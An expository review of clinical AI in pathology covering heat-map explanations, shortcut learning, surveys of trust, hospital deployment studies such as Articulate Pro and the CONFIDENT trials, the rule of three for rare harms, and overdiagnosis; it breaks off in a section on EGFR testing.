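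Some researchers train models so that attention has more influence on the result. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology* without losing accuracy compared with strong existing models. Removing the highest-attention tiles lowered their model's confidence more than it lowered that of a standard attention model. *CAR-MIL* (2026) uses a related method and also reports more reliable attention.

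### Shortcuts found with explanations

Good explanations can help developers find faults before a model reaches a hospital. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues examined a model that predicts human papillomavirus (HPV) infection in head and neck cancers with an AUROC of 0.90. They counted the types of cell in the 10% of tiles that mattered most on each slide. The HPV-positive slides fell into groups, which suggested that the model used different signs for different patients.

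In one group, the important tiles contained many immune cells inside the tumour, a known sign of HPV. In another, the immune cells were outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil, where HPV often causes cancer. The model may have learned to recognise the tonsil instead of the infection. If so, it could wrongly label an HPV-negative tonsil cancer as positive. A third group included five positive slides on which a pathologist found no typical sign of HPV. The model may have detected a new sign of HPV or used another shortcut, but the maps can't show which it did.

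Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used edited slides for the same purpose. By adding or removing tissue, they found that models trained to detect breast cancer metastases could miss small tumours and be misled by tissue that contained no tumour. Both faults would matter in a hospital, and both are hard to find from attention maps. Such work takes time and many slides, so it suits a developer or an independent evaluator better than a pathologist reporting a single case.

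### Whether maps help pathologists catch errors

A pathologist needs an explanation most when the model's output is wrong. None of the tests above measured how many of the model's errors pathologists caught when they were shown heat maps.

Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) describe *The Explainability Paradox*, an early user study, as the first to combine qualitative and quantitative methods to examine how people respond to explanations in digital pathology. In their questionnaire, participants rated how intelligible, informative and valuable they found seven kinds of explanation for the output of a tool that scores Ki-67, a marker of dividing cells. Pathologists clearly preferred visual explanations. But a preference is weak evidence of safety, since people may like an explanation because it is quick to accept. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, in which an expert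 interprets a heat map to fit what they already expect.

A better experiment would show pathologists right and wrong outputs, with and without a heat map, and count how many of each they accept. Both counts matter because a map that made pathologists suspicious of everything would also lead them to reject more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of wrong outputs that pathologists reject, researchers would need about 150 independent readings of wrong outputs with the map and 150 without it. A model that errs on 5% of slides would have to read about 3,000 slides to produce 150 errors, so researchers would probably have to plant errors.

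In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted the model's wrong prediction in 93 of 120 readings, though they might have made some of those mistakes without the model.

### The dispute over opaque models

Some researchers think doctors should not use a result they cannot examine. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues that clinicians can't justify or contest advice they don't understand, and that without explanations a model may be "right for the wrong reason". The hospital signatures and confounded markers described earlier show this is a real danger.

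Others consider proven reliability more important than explanations. The European Society for Medical Oncology convened 37 experts to agree on requirements for AI-based biomarkers. According to Innani and colleagues, the panel made performance, generalisability and a sound reference standard essential, but only recommended explainability. Innani and colleagues also cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current explanations often give false hope for decisions about individual patients. On this view, AI is like a blood test, where doctors rarely know how the analyser works but rely on evidence that it works.

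Tests of heat maps weaken the argument for explanation, because a pathologist who studies an unfaithful map doesn't learn how the model reached its result. Another weakness of the argument is that checking a result is different from understanding the model. If a tool flags a gland as cancer, the pathologist can examine the gland, and how the tool reached its result hardly matters. A heat map doesn't make a prediction of microsatellite instability easier to check, because that still requires the laboratory test.

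Prognostic predictions have no such test. *Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) into colorectal cancer reporting* (Bräutigam, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a bowel cancer model, DoMore-v1-CRC, whose biological basis is unknown. Its developers validated it on 1,122 patients, and it predicted death from the cancer better than most established markers, including how deeply the tumour had grown. Rejecting it for being opaque would mean relying on markers that are easier to understand but less accurate.

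Researchers can sometimes turn an opaque AI finding into one that pathologists can check. Bräutigam and colleagues describe how AI linked prognosis in bowel cancer to tumour beside fat. Researchers turned this into a criterion called SARIFA, which requires tumour cells to be in direct contact with fat cells near the tumour's advancing edge. A pathologist can look for this contact under a microscope without AI.

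The comparison with blood tests is fair only if the AI has similar evidence and similar checks. Innani and colleagues note that established devices have years of validation and well-known limitations, and that most pathology models have neither. Laboratories also run control samples with known results to check whether an analyser has drifted. A comparable check for AI would need more than stored image files, which can reveal a change in the software but not in the scanner. Rescanning the same glass slides would reveal a change in the scanner, but detecting a change in the stain would require freshly stained slices from a stored tissue block.

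Good validation can also encourage people to trust individual results too much. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes clinicians who unconditionally trusted a model's predictions for patients, including some the research team knew to be wrong. The clinicians explained that the models had performed well on large international datasets. This anecdote comes from outside pathology, but the mistake is a natural one. A model can perform well overall and still be wrong for some patients, such as five in every 100 if it is 95% accurate.

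Innani and colleagues argue that explanations are not always necessary but help to build trust, especially for new tools and high-stakes decisions. I think the evidence favours making reliability the condition for using a tool on patients, and using explanations mainly to find faults beforehand. Pathologists also need contestability, Innani and colleagues' term for the ability to override the output, record the disagreement and trigger a review, none of which requires a heat map.

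### What pathologists and the public say

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system*, surveyed 224 pathologists from more than 120 Chinese hospitals in August 2024. They recruited through a cervical cancer research network and asked participants to pass the survey on. Nobody knows how many pathologists received it, so the response rate can't be calculated. The reported margin of error of about 6 percentage points accounts for chance but not for the possibility that people interested in AI were more likely to answer.

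| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust the AI's results | 54.5% |
| Unsure whether to trust them | 43.8% |
| Distrust them | 1.7% |
| Worry that AI could lead to diagnostic errors | 82.1% |
| Would re-examine the case if the AI disagreed with them | 83.9% |

More than half of the pathologists trusted the AI's results, yet four in five worried about errors. Their reasons for trust help to explain this, because they concerned the tool's usefulness rather than its accuracy. Of the 122 who trusted the AI, 113 cited faster diagnosis and 113 cited a lighter workload.

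Only 85 of the participants had used such a system. Of these, 58% had encountered inaccurate results, more than 90% said they verified the output, and 98% found the system helpful. They evidently didn't need it to be free of errors to find it useful.

Other surveys have narrower samples. *Perspectives on Reducing Barriers to the Adoption of Digital and Computational Pathology* (2025) interviewed five pathologists by telephone to help design its questions, then surveyed 63 in the United States in July 2024. Respondents received $60 each and had to have some familiarity with digital pathology already. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a German study that combined a survey with interviews, recruited mainly through radiology and cancer organisations and added pathologists through hospital mailing lists. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate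 biopsy reporting*, eight of the 11 pathologists in the study answered the final survey, and all eight felt confident using the AI, but the other three could have felt differently.

In the largest survey of the public, *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, Lewis, Groarke and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,518 UK adults from an online panel, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 97% supported pathologists using AI to help diagnose cancer, but 60% did not support AI diagnosing it alone. Only 23% had been somewhat or moderately aware that anyone was developing AI for pathology. In their written answers, people asked for human oversight and firmer evidence of benefit.

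Fewer people, 46%, withheld support from AI working alone on biological markers that guide treatment, although a predicted marker is the harder of the two for a pathologist to check. Respondents may not have known this, since the survey described the technology in lay terms. The survey went out on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answers predate most people's experience of AI chatbots.

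Lewis and colleagues cite a survey of 1,276 British men who had undergone a prostate biopsy, in which 83% supported using AI alongside a professional's decision. This figure does not show how patients would feel after an AI error in their own case.

### Stated and warranted trust

Surveys measure stated trust, which is how much people say they trust a tool. Warranted trust is the amount that the tool's record on similar slides justifies. Stated trust can be higher or lower than warranted trust, and a single question such as "Do you trust the AI?" can't reveal the gap, because the same tool may deserve different amounts of trust for different outputs. In the earlier example of a laboratory with few cancers, an unflagged slide was almost certainly benign, but most alerts were false, so a pathologist there should rely much more on the absence of an alert than on an alert.

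Stated trust seems to be related to behaviour. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which used tasks outside pathology, people relied too much on AI advice most often when they rated their trust at 9 or 10. Those with low trust more often rejected advice they should have taken. The correlations were strong, between −0.74 and −0.90 for low trust and unwise rejection, but they come from grouping all the interactions by trust level, which removes most of the variation between individuals. A pathologist's trust score would therefore predict that person's behaviour much less well.

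Self-reports are also weak evidence of how carefully pathologists check AI results. More than 90% of the Chinese users said they verified the results, but "verify" could mean a full second reading or a glance at the highlighted region. Users also can't report errors they didn't notice. A laboratory could learn more by recording how often its pathologists overrule the AI and how often later tests show that the pathologists were right.

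### Views on who is liable

Ye and colleagues asked who should be responsible for a diagnostic error involving AI. Of the 224 pathologists, 46% named the pathologist, 36% the AI's developers and 12.5% the hospital. These opinions may not match Chinese law, and only 41% of participants said they knew the legal and ethical issues around medical AI.

The split is understandable, because responsibility may depend on what the tool does. If the AI misses a tumour that is clearly visible on the slide, the pathologist could have found it. If a model wrongly predicts a molecular marker, the fault may lie with the developer's validation or with the hospital's decision to omit the laboratory test. If a scanner update shifts the model's scores, the hospital may be responsible for failing to recalibrate it. A survey question about "errors" in general can't separate these cases.

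Liability could also change how pathologists respond to the AI's advice. Pathologists who expect to be blamed for dismissing a correct alert have a reason to order an extra stain after every alert, even when the slide looks clearly benign, while those who expect the developer to be blamed have less reason to check. Ye and colleagues did not ask whether participants' views on responsibility affected what they did with the AI's results.

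## Studies of AI in working hospitals

To learn how AI affects real pathology reports, researchers have to install it in a hospital laboratory and follow cases as they arrive. Patients' care depends on the results, so the laboratory needs safeguards, and these largely determine which errors a study can detect.

### The design of Articulate Pro

Articulate Pro, the NHS study of AI for prostate biopsies, began in June 2022 and ran for about two years. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* gives the study's results for 1,613 cases, each one man's set of biopsies, from hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. The paper labels the hospitals sites A, B and C without identifying which is which.

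Pathologists used Paige Prostate, which labels each slide as suspicious or not, marks the most suspicious spot and suggests a grade. Nobody adjusted it for the local scanners or stains. The team introduced it in four phases.

| Phase | When pathologists saw the AI output | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Never | 303 | 136 | 125 |
| 2. Pilot | After their own diagnosis | 25 | 13 | 10 |
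| 3. Second read | After their own diagnosis | 250 | 136 | 11 |
| 4. Concurrent read | Whenever they wished | 336 | 157 | 111 |

Pathologists read 1,049 cases with AI. In the second-read phase, they opened the AI output only after finishing each case as usual, including any extra stains, and locking their report in the study's software. If the output differed from their report on whether the man had cancer or ASAP, or on his highest grade, they had to order IHC or consult a colleague before issuing the report. The team did not count differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5, which rarely affect immediate treatment.

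This procedure took so much time that site C abandoned it after 11 cases. The second-read results come from the 386 cases at the other two sites.

### Changed diagnoses and grades

The second read led to changes in 21 of the 386 reports (5.4%). Nineteen were changes of grade, one was from benign to cancer and one was from benign to ASAP. Panels of hospital specialists judged that five of the changes (1.3% of all reports) could have affected the patient's care. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 0.4% to 3%.

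Judging by the team's list of every changed case, the AI was better at prompting a review than at supplying the grade. The final grade matched the AI's in only 9 of the 19 grade changes but matched the second opinion in 18. In two cases the AI suggested a higher grade than the pathologist had given, and the final grade was lower. In another, the AI had agreed with the grade that the pathologist later changed.

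Some of these changes might have happened without AI. Checking was compulsory for the 142 of 386 cases (37%) in which the pathologist disagreed with the AI. Pathologists often differ on grade, so a second opinion on that many cases would probably have changed a few anyway. For a fair comparison, a colleague would have needed to review a random set of cases without any AI output.

The colleague could also see the first pathologist's opinion and the AI's. The team replies that pathologists normally consult each other this way. That is a good reason for the design, but the colleague's access to both opinions makes the final grade a weak test of whether the AI was right.

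*Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading*, a Dutch study of the same software, found more changes. Specialists graded biopsies without AI and then with it, and changed the grade in 30 of 182 entries with tumour (16.5%), usually by one step. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one man can have several entries and a change to one may not alter his highest grade.

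The change from benign to cancer in Articulate Pro shows how pathologists may behave differently when they know an AI output is coming. The pathologist had seen a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering an IHC stain. The pathologist then locked in a benign report, expecting the AI to flag the area and confirm the need for the stain. The AI did flag it, and the final diagnosis was Grade Group 1 cancer. The team said the pathologist would have ordered the stain if there had been no AI.

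This case is one of the five that could have affected care, but the AI probably did not find a cancer that the hospital would otherwise have missed. The first read in a second-read study is therefore not quite the same as working without AI. Leaving a doubt for the software to settle is also risky, because if the AI had not flagged the area, the pathologist might have issued the benign report without ordering a stain.

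The opposite effect is also possible. The team suggests that pathologists may have examined their slides more carefully than usual in this phase so that the AI would not outperform them. This or chance could explain why ASAP was more common at site A than at baseline (9.2% of cases versus 6.0%).

### False alerts and missed cases

The team also measured the AI's accuracy on its own, counting both cancer and ASAP as positive.

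| Phase and site | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unflagged cases with a final diagnosis of cancer or ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second read, A | 96.7% | 59.0% | 7 of 30 |
| Second read, B | 96.4% | 76.9% | 4 of 24 |
| Concurrent read, A | 99.3% | 89.6% | 2 of 62 |
| Concurrent read, B | 100% | 82.4% | 0 of 28 |
| Concurrent read, C | 95.3% | 100% | 4 of 30 |

In the second-read phase, the AI flagged 22 of the 65 men whose final diagnosis was benign, a per-case specificity of 66%. This is lower than the per-slide specificity in most studies, partly because a false alert on any one slide makes the whole case a false positive.

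Fifteen of the 17 cases that the AI missed were ASAP, which has no clear criteria and which Paige's developers did not train the software to recognise separately. The other two were cancers, out of about 740 cancer cases in the two phases. That is a good result, but the scoring was generous because an alert anywhere in a positive case counted as a detection, even if it pointed to the wrong place.

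A more serious problem is that the reference standard was the final diagnosis, which the pathologist made after seeing the AI output. Suppose 100 men have cancer, the AI flags 95 of them, and the pathologist finds two of the other five. The final reports then list 97 cancers, and the three that both missed count as correct negatives. The AI's measured sensitivity is therefore 95 in 97 (98%) instead of 95 in 100 (95%).

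The team acknowledges this limitation and explains that an expert panel would have delayed patients' reports. But a panel could have avoided this delay by reviewing a random sample of cases after the hospitals had issued the reports.

The rise in specificity at site A, from 59.0% to 89.6%, is also puzzling. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the site's confidence intervals for the two phases do not overlap (42% to 74% and 80% to 96%). The team nevertheless describes the intervals for the two phases as "not so dissimilar" and thinks the small number of benign cases is the most likely reason for the rise. Pathologists reading alongside the AI might have accepted more of its false alerts as ASAP, which would make it look more specific, but ASAP became less common at site A in that phase, so this explanation doesn't fit well either.

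### Extra stains and reporting times

The team measured the effect on workload by comparing the baseline phase with the concurrent-read phase. The last two columns below are adjusted for the mix of diagnoses.

| Site | Cases with IHC, no AI | Cases with IHC, with AI | Odds ratio for IHC | Change in reporting time (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118 of 303 (39%) | 81 of 336 (24%) | 0.50 | −30.1 hours (−40.7 to −19.5) |
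| B | 35 of 136 (26%) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 0.43 | +6.4 hours (−7.8 to +20.6) |
| C | 50 of 125 (40%) | 23 of 111 (21%) | 0.33 | −28.9 hours (−61.1 to +3.4) |

At site C, the share of cases with IHC fell by about half, so an odds ratio of 0.33 does not mean that two thirds of the stains disappeared. The drop was statistically significant at all three sites, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Other changes between the two phases are harder to rule out. Only two of the four pathologists who did concurrent reads at site C had taken part in the baseline. The share of biopsies taken through the rectum or with a template fell from 48% to 14% at site C and rose from 49% to 67% at site A, and the team did not adjust for this. The team says that laboratory procedures did not change in any major way and that the average number of cores per case was similar.

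Fewer stains are a benefit only if the omitted ones would have shown nothing important. The team believes AI made pathologists more certain, so they needed less confirmation. But nobody later stained the cases pathologists had chosen not to stain, so the study can't show whether any contained a cancer.

The team finds it reassuring that the mix of diagnoses did not change significantly once AI was in use. This is weak evidence at site C, where the share of benign cases fell from 34% to 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly no change to a fall of more than 20 percentage points.

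Reporting time ran from the specimen's arrival in the laboratory to the pathologist's final approval, so most of it was waiting. It fell significantly only at site A. The team points out that site A had the most cases and had built the AI fully into its computer system. They add that at site B a second pathologist reads every case in time for the treatment meeting, so reporting time depends on the meeting date. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. The University of Oxford's announcement that patients "could potentially receive results a day sooner" is therefore based mainly on results from one hospital.

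### What the pathologists thought

Eight of the 11 pathologists answered the final survey. All eight said they would use the AI if it were available, seven of them for every case. Two did not find its grading output easy to interpret, and three were concerned that it might influence their own grades. Only one expected AI to reduce requests for IHC, although requests had fallen at every site.

The pathologists ranked the AI as most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it flagged nothing. All eight were confident that most unflagged cases would prove benign, and most did, but 11 of 54 in the second-read phase and 6 of 120 in the concurrent phase ended with a diagnosis of ASAP or cancer. The team warns that pathologists who rely too heavily on the AI could miss such cases, and advises them to keep examining all the tissue.

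### Specialists, company involvement and technical failures

All the pathologists specialised in urological disease, and the team describes them as a self-selected group interested in AI. The team argues that general pathologists would benefit more. Reader studies support this, but the larynx experiment by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggests that wrong advice also does more harm to less experienced readers.

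The team estimates that AI could improve 3,000 to 5,000 prostate reports a year across the UK. They reached that figure by applying the 5.4% from two specialist centres to every hospital and assuming that each change was an improvement.

Two of the paper's authors worked for Paige during the study, and the company helped design the study and write the paper. The team says that Paige took no part in analysing or interpreting the data, and that government funding paid for the project. The study's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), gives a submission date of July 2022, after the listed start of enrolment in April 2022. It also lists tumour length and the number of cores with cancer among the main outcomes, whereas the paper focuses on diagnosis and grade.

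The study provides little information about how often the software fails. The team did not record technical failures systematically, though it says the system was available nearly all the time. It excluded 47 of 1,660 cases, 14 of them because of problems with the AI platform, such as slides that had not uploaded. Only cases with a successful AI reading were included, so the results do not reflect the effect of technical failures.

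The study did not follow patients long enough to show whether AI affected their survival or the spread of their cancer. The team calls this essential future work and plans a separate paper on cost.

### The CONFIDENT trials

University Medical Center Utrecht, in the Netherlands, built a check for missed tumours into its two CONFIDENT trials. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step* describes finding a reference standard as a major challenge in live trials. Tumour detection has one because the laboratory can use immunohistochemistry (IHC) on every case that looks negative, but grading has no equivalent.

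*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the breast cancer trial, CONFIDENT-B. The trial included 190 specimens of sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to which a tumour is likely to spread. The laboratory switched every two weeks between reading with AI (100 specimens) and without it (90). Largely the same pathologists therefore read both groups over the same months, which avoids the main weakness of a before-and-after comparison. Whenever a pathologist saw no tumour on the H&E slides, with or without AI, the laboratory added IHC.

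The extra stain revealed micrometastases (deposits smaller than 2 millimetres) that the pathologists had missed on H&E. They had found 8 of 10 on H&E with AI and 7 of 14 without it. These numbers are too small to rule out chance as the reason for the large apparent improvement.

Pathologists using the AI missed two micrometastases. The AI had outlined one of them in yellow and orange, for low and medium suspicion, but the pathologist overlooked the outlines. Pathologists had about ten outlines to review per slide and about nine slides per specimen, so a specimen could have nearly a hundred outlines. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues conclude that pathologists must check even the low-suspicion outlines and that the software needs a better display. The other micrometastasis lay in tissue burnt during surgery and was visible only with immunohistochemistry (IHC).

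The trial's main result was that pathologists used less IHC per metastasis found when they had AI. They needed the stain to find 10 of 25 metastases with AI (40%) and 15 of 34 without AI (44%), which is almost no difference. The reduction became significant only after an adjustment for the size of the metastases (relative risk 0.68, confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88). The adjustment is reasonable because the group without AI had more large metastases, which are easy to see.

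This measure also leaves out specimens without metastases, which need most of the staining. Fewer of the specimens read with AI contained a metastasis, so about 85% of them needed IHC under the trial's rules, compared with 79% of the others. The trial therefore showed a potential saving but no fall in total staining.

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose saving more by omitting IHC when an AI-assisted pathologist finds no tumour, except in patients who have already had drug treatment. They note that the AI missed only one micrometastasis, which was in burnt tissue. But patients would depend on the pathologist and the AI together, and together they missed two of ten micrometastases on H&E. IHC caught both, and the proposal would remove that check. The researchers accept that the policy might at some point miss a relevant micrometastasis, but consider this risk smaller than the cost of searching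 for isolated tumour cells that would not change treatment.

The prostate trial, CONFIDENT-P, had 82 patients. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) report in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that patients with detected cancer were 45% less likely to have IHC when pathologists used AI (relative risk 0.55). However, pathologists in the control group read the H&E and IHC slides together, while those using AI ordered IHC as needed and for all slides that looked negative. Much of the reduction could have come from looking at the H&E slide before ordering IHC, which a laboratory can do without AI.

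The AI did not save significant time in this trial. The median time per H&E slide was 139 seconds with it and 112 without. In CONFIDENT-B, pathologists were faster with AI, but that result came from only 27 timed readings, 23 of them by one person. The registry entry for both trials, ISRCTN's *Using artificial intelligence to help doctors and scientists in the lab* (2023), dates from May 2023, the month enrolment in CONFIDENT-B ended. Earlier registration would have protected better against choosing outcomes after seeing the data.

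### Second reads in routine use

Some laboratories have used AI as a second reader outside a trial. The review *Digital Pathology* describes a large Israeli laboratory where Ibex's Galen Prostate checked more than 900 cases before the final report. It raised 560 cancer alerts, and pathologists followed up 9% of them, or about 50, with further slices or IHC. The other 510 or so were not necessarily false, since pathologists chose which alerts to follow up.

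*Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning* describes two stomach cancers that pathologists missed in their initial reports but the AI detected during daily work. In one, a few tumour cells lay beneath a normal-looking surface, and the patient's later surgical specimen also showed cancer. In the other, the cancer cells looked harmless.

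These cases show that a second reader can catch mistakes. They don't show how often this happens, or how many cancers both the pathologist and the AI missed. A laboratory that re-examines only the slides the AI flags can find cancers the pathologist missed, but not those the AI missed too. To estimate how many both missed, it also needs to check a random sample of the slides on which neither found cancer.

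### Randomised trials

A randomised trial would deal with many of the weaknesses of a before-and-after study, but "randomised" can describe different designs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports two studies of the lung model PulmoFoundation at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, China. One was a randomised trial in which eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without AI. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, and the AI's advice was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The trial randomised whether a pathologist started with or without AI, not how the hospital diagnosed a patient, so it was a reader study like those described earlier.

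The other study followed 1,357 consecutive patients and recorded the model's predictions before the final diagnosis, without using them in care. This silent design can reveal a drop in accuracy before anyone is harmed. The AUROC for predicting spread to the lymph nodes from the main tumour fell from 0.975 on archived cases to 0.849 on the new patients. The model wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. It remained accurate at distinguishing benign from malignant biopsies, with an AUROC of 0.992.

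Nanfang Hospital has registered two larger, multicentre randomised trials. The first, *AI-Assisted Pathologist Performance Improvement*, began in November 2025 and plans to enrol 1,000 participants, with the main data due in June 2027. It compares AI-assisted with ordinary diagnosis of stomach cancer, and its registry entry lists accuracy, reading time, report quality, and pathologists' confidence and satisfaction as measures. The second, *AI Models in Clinical Pathology Diagnosis*, covers many diseases. The trial listing by Syfrah (2026) gives the AUROC as its main outcome, with data due in December 2028. Researchers will assess that outcome within a week of the diagnosis, so a cancer discovered a year later would not count.

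### Safety and the rule of three

The Articulate Pro study showed that three hospitals could run AI software in ordinary work while specialists made the final decisions. The University of Oxford announced the study under a headline stating that AI "can be safely deployed" in the NHS, but serious harm could be too rare for a study of this size to detect.

If a harmful error occurs in a share p of cases, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

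(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

When a study finds no events in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 3/n (the rule of three).

| Cases checked, no harm found | Harm could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1 in 8 |
| 386 | 1 in 129 |
| 1,049 | 1 in 350 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row applies to CONFIDENT-B, which had 24 micrometastases in total. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues also note that missing none of 24 does not mean the AI would miss none of 1,000. The third row matches the number of cases read with AI in Articulate Pro. The UK carries out roughly 70,000 to 100,000 prostate biopsies a year, so a harm rate of 1 in 350 would affect 200 to 290 men a year. Articulate Pro did not find such a rate, but it could not have ruled one out even if every case had gone well.

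The rule also applies to claims of perfect accuracy. PulmoFoundation's developers propose that biopsies the model confidently predicts are malignant could skip review by a second pathologist. They required at least 99% of these predictions to be correct, and all 172 that met their confidence threshold were. The upper limit for the error rate is 3/172, or 1.7%, which is above the 1% they allowed. They also chose the threshold using the same patients, so the true limit is probably higher.

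Only cases that someone has checked should count towards n. If follow-up would reveal only half of the harmful errors, 3,000 apparently safe cases support an upper limit on the harmful error rate of 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. Errors can also cluster, because one scanner fault may affect every slide that day. 3,000 cases from a single well-run laboratory also provide little evidence about a fault that occurs elsewhere.

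Showing that AI makes care safer or more dangerous takes many more cases, because pathologists also make mistakes without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a randomised trial would need about 23,500 cases in each group. Few hospitals could supply that many. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes an Israeli laboratory that introduced Ibex's breast product as a second reader in December 2019. The laboratory handles about 7,000 breast biopsies a year, so it would need nearly seven years to supply enough cases for both groups. Several laboratories would have to pool their cases and agree beforehand on what counts as a serious error.

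## Effects on further tests, repeat biopsies and referrals

A pathology report determines what happens to the patient next. A false positive can lead to an extra stain, a second opinion or another biopsy, and a false negative can end a patient's follow-up. A higher grade can move a man with prostate cancer from monitoring to surgery or radiotherapy. Few studies of pathology AI have followed patients to see whether these effects occur. More have calculated how many tests a hospital could skip if a model were used to decide who needed them.

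### Repeat biopsies and changes of treatment

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes what happened to the five men in Articulate Pro's second-read phase whose changed reports could have affected their care. The man whose report changed from benign to Grade Group 1 cancer went onto active surveillance. The man whose report changed from benign to ASAP continued to have blood tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA).

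The other three men's grades changed. One could now choose active surveillance but opted for radical treatment (surgery or radiotherapy) anyway. For another, doctors became more likely to offer radical treatment than watchful waiting. They no longer offered active surveillance to the last man, and he had treatment. The study can't show whether his new grade was right, so he may have avoided a dangerous delay or risked the side effects of treatment unnecessarily.

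AI could most easily change the number of repeat biopsies by changing how often pathologists report ASAP. A false alert might persuade a pathologist to report ASAP instead of benign tissue, and the man might then have another biopsy. If the AI flags nothing and the pathologist drops a justified suspicion, the man misses that follow-up. At site A, pathologists reported ASAP in 6.0% of cases before they used the AI and 3.9% when they used it. The difference was about five men and could easily be due to chance. Second opinions at the same hospital fell from 8.3% to 5.7% of cases, which was also not a statistically significant change.

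Sessile serrated lesions are bowel polyps that can turn into cancer, but they look much like harmless hyperplastic polyps. Which label a polyp gets can change how doctors monitor the patient. Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026), in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, report that experts reclassify about 11% of polyps first labelled hyperplastic as sessile serrated lesions. A model that did the same could prevent some cancers, but it would also lead to more repeat colonoscopies, many of them for people who would never have developed cancer.

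### The overdiagnosis argument

Overdiagnosis means finding an abnormality that meets the definition of cancer but would never have caused symptoms or death. The diagnosis is correct, unlike a false positive, but the patient gains nothing from it and may be harmed by treatment.

In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (2019), the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the physician Gilbert Welch warned that AI could make this worse. Pathologists mostly agree about large, obvious cancers but often disagree about very small ones, and nobody can tell from the slide which of those would ever do harm. They argue that a model trained on pathologists' labels learns what pathologists call cancer, not which patients need treatment. In a passage that Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint* quotes, they write that machine learning "cannot solve the gold-standard problem, but it could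 further expose it".

An accuracy study would not show the harm of detecting cancers that would never have grown. Suppose pathologists find 400 cancers in 1,000 men and miss ten tiny ones of this kind. A model that finds all 410 would raise sensitivity from 97.6% to 100% without benefiting any patient.

A model that copies the pathologists' threshold increases overdiagnosis only if it also finds small lesions that pathologists overlook, or if more people are tested. Adamson and Welch expected both. In the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, they predicted that AI would find subtler abnormalities on mammograms, leading to more biopsies and more borderline tissue for pathologists to judge. Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* adds that faster, cheaper reading could encourage doctors to order more tests.

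There is some evidence for each step, but none of it is conclusive. The man in Articulate Pro who gained a Grade Group 1 diagnosis had only a tiny area of cancer, which is a plausible case of overdiagnosis, but he was only one of 386 men.

Easier testing can greatly increase diagnoses, as a British trial that did not use AI showed. General practices offered patients on acid-suppressing drugs a test for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that occasionally leads to cancer. *Screening for Barrett's esophagus and esophageal adenocarcinoma* reports that although only 24% took the test, diagnoses rose tenfold. Some of those patients will benefit from early treatment, but most people with Barrett's never develop cancer, and those diagnosed may have years of endoscopies.

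Researchers would need to compare similar populations with and without AI for many years to measure overdiagnosis directly. If the AI group had more early cancers but no fewer advanced cancers or deaths, many of the extra diagnoses would probably be overdiagnoses. None of the hospital studies described earlier lasted long enough to show this.

Adamson and Welch propose that a diverse panel of pathologists label each training biopsy as unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, or disputed. Doctors could then consider gentler treatment for disputed lesions. Panels would be expensive for models trained on many thousands of slides, and a disputed lesion is not necessarily harmless. But patients would at least learn that experts disagree, which they can't learn from a single "cancer" label. A model that abstains when uncertain is not a substitute, since it may be confident about a lesion that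 pathologists disagree about.

AI can also spare patients and laboratories unnecessary work, as the drop in IHC use in Articulate Pro suggests, and this is the main reply to the overdiagnosis argument. The clearest figures come from models used to decide who gets a further test. Models that predict molecular markers also avoid much of the labelling problem, because their reference standard is a laboratory test instead of a pathologist's opinion about what counts as cancer.

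### Fewer rapid tests in lung cancer

Doctors need to know if a lung adenocarcinoma has an EGFR mutation before they choose the first drug. Full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks, so some hospitals run a rapid test first. The rapid test uses up tissue from a tiny biopsy, leaving up to a quarter of samples unsuitable for sequencing. It also misses some rarer mutations.

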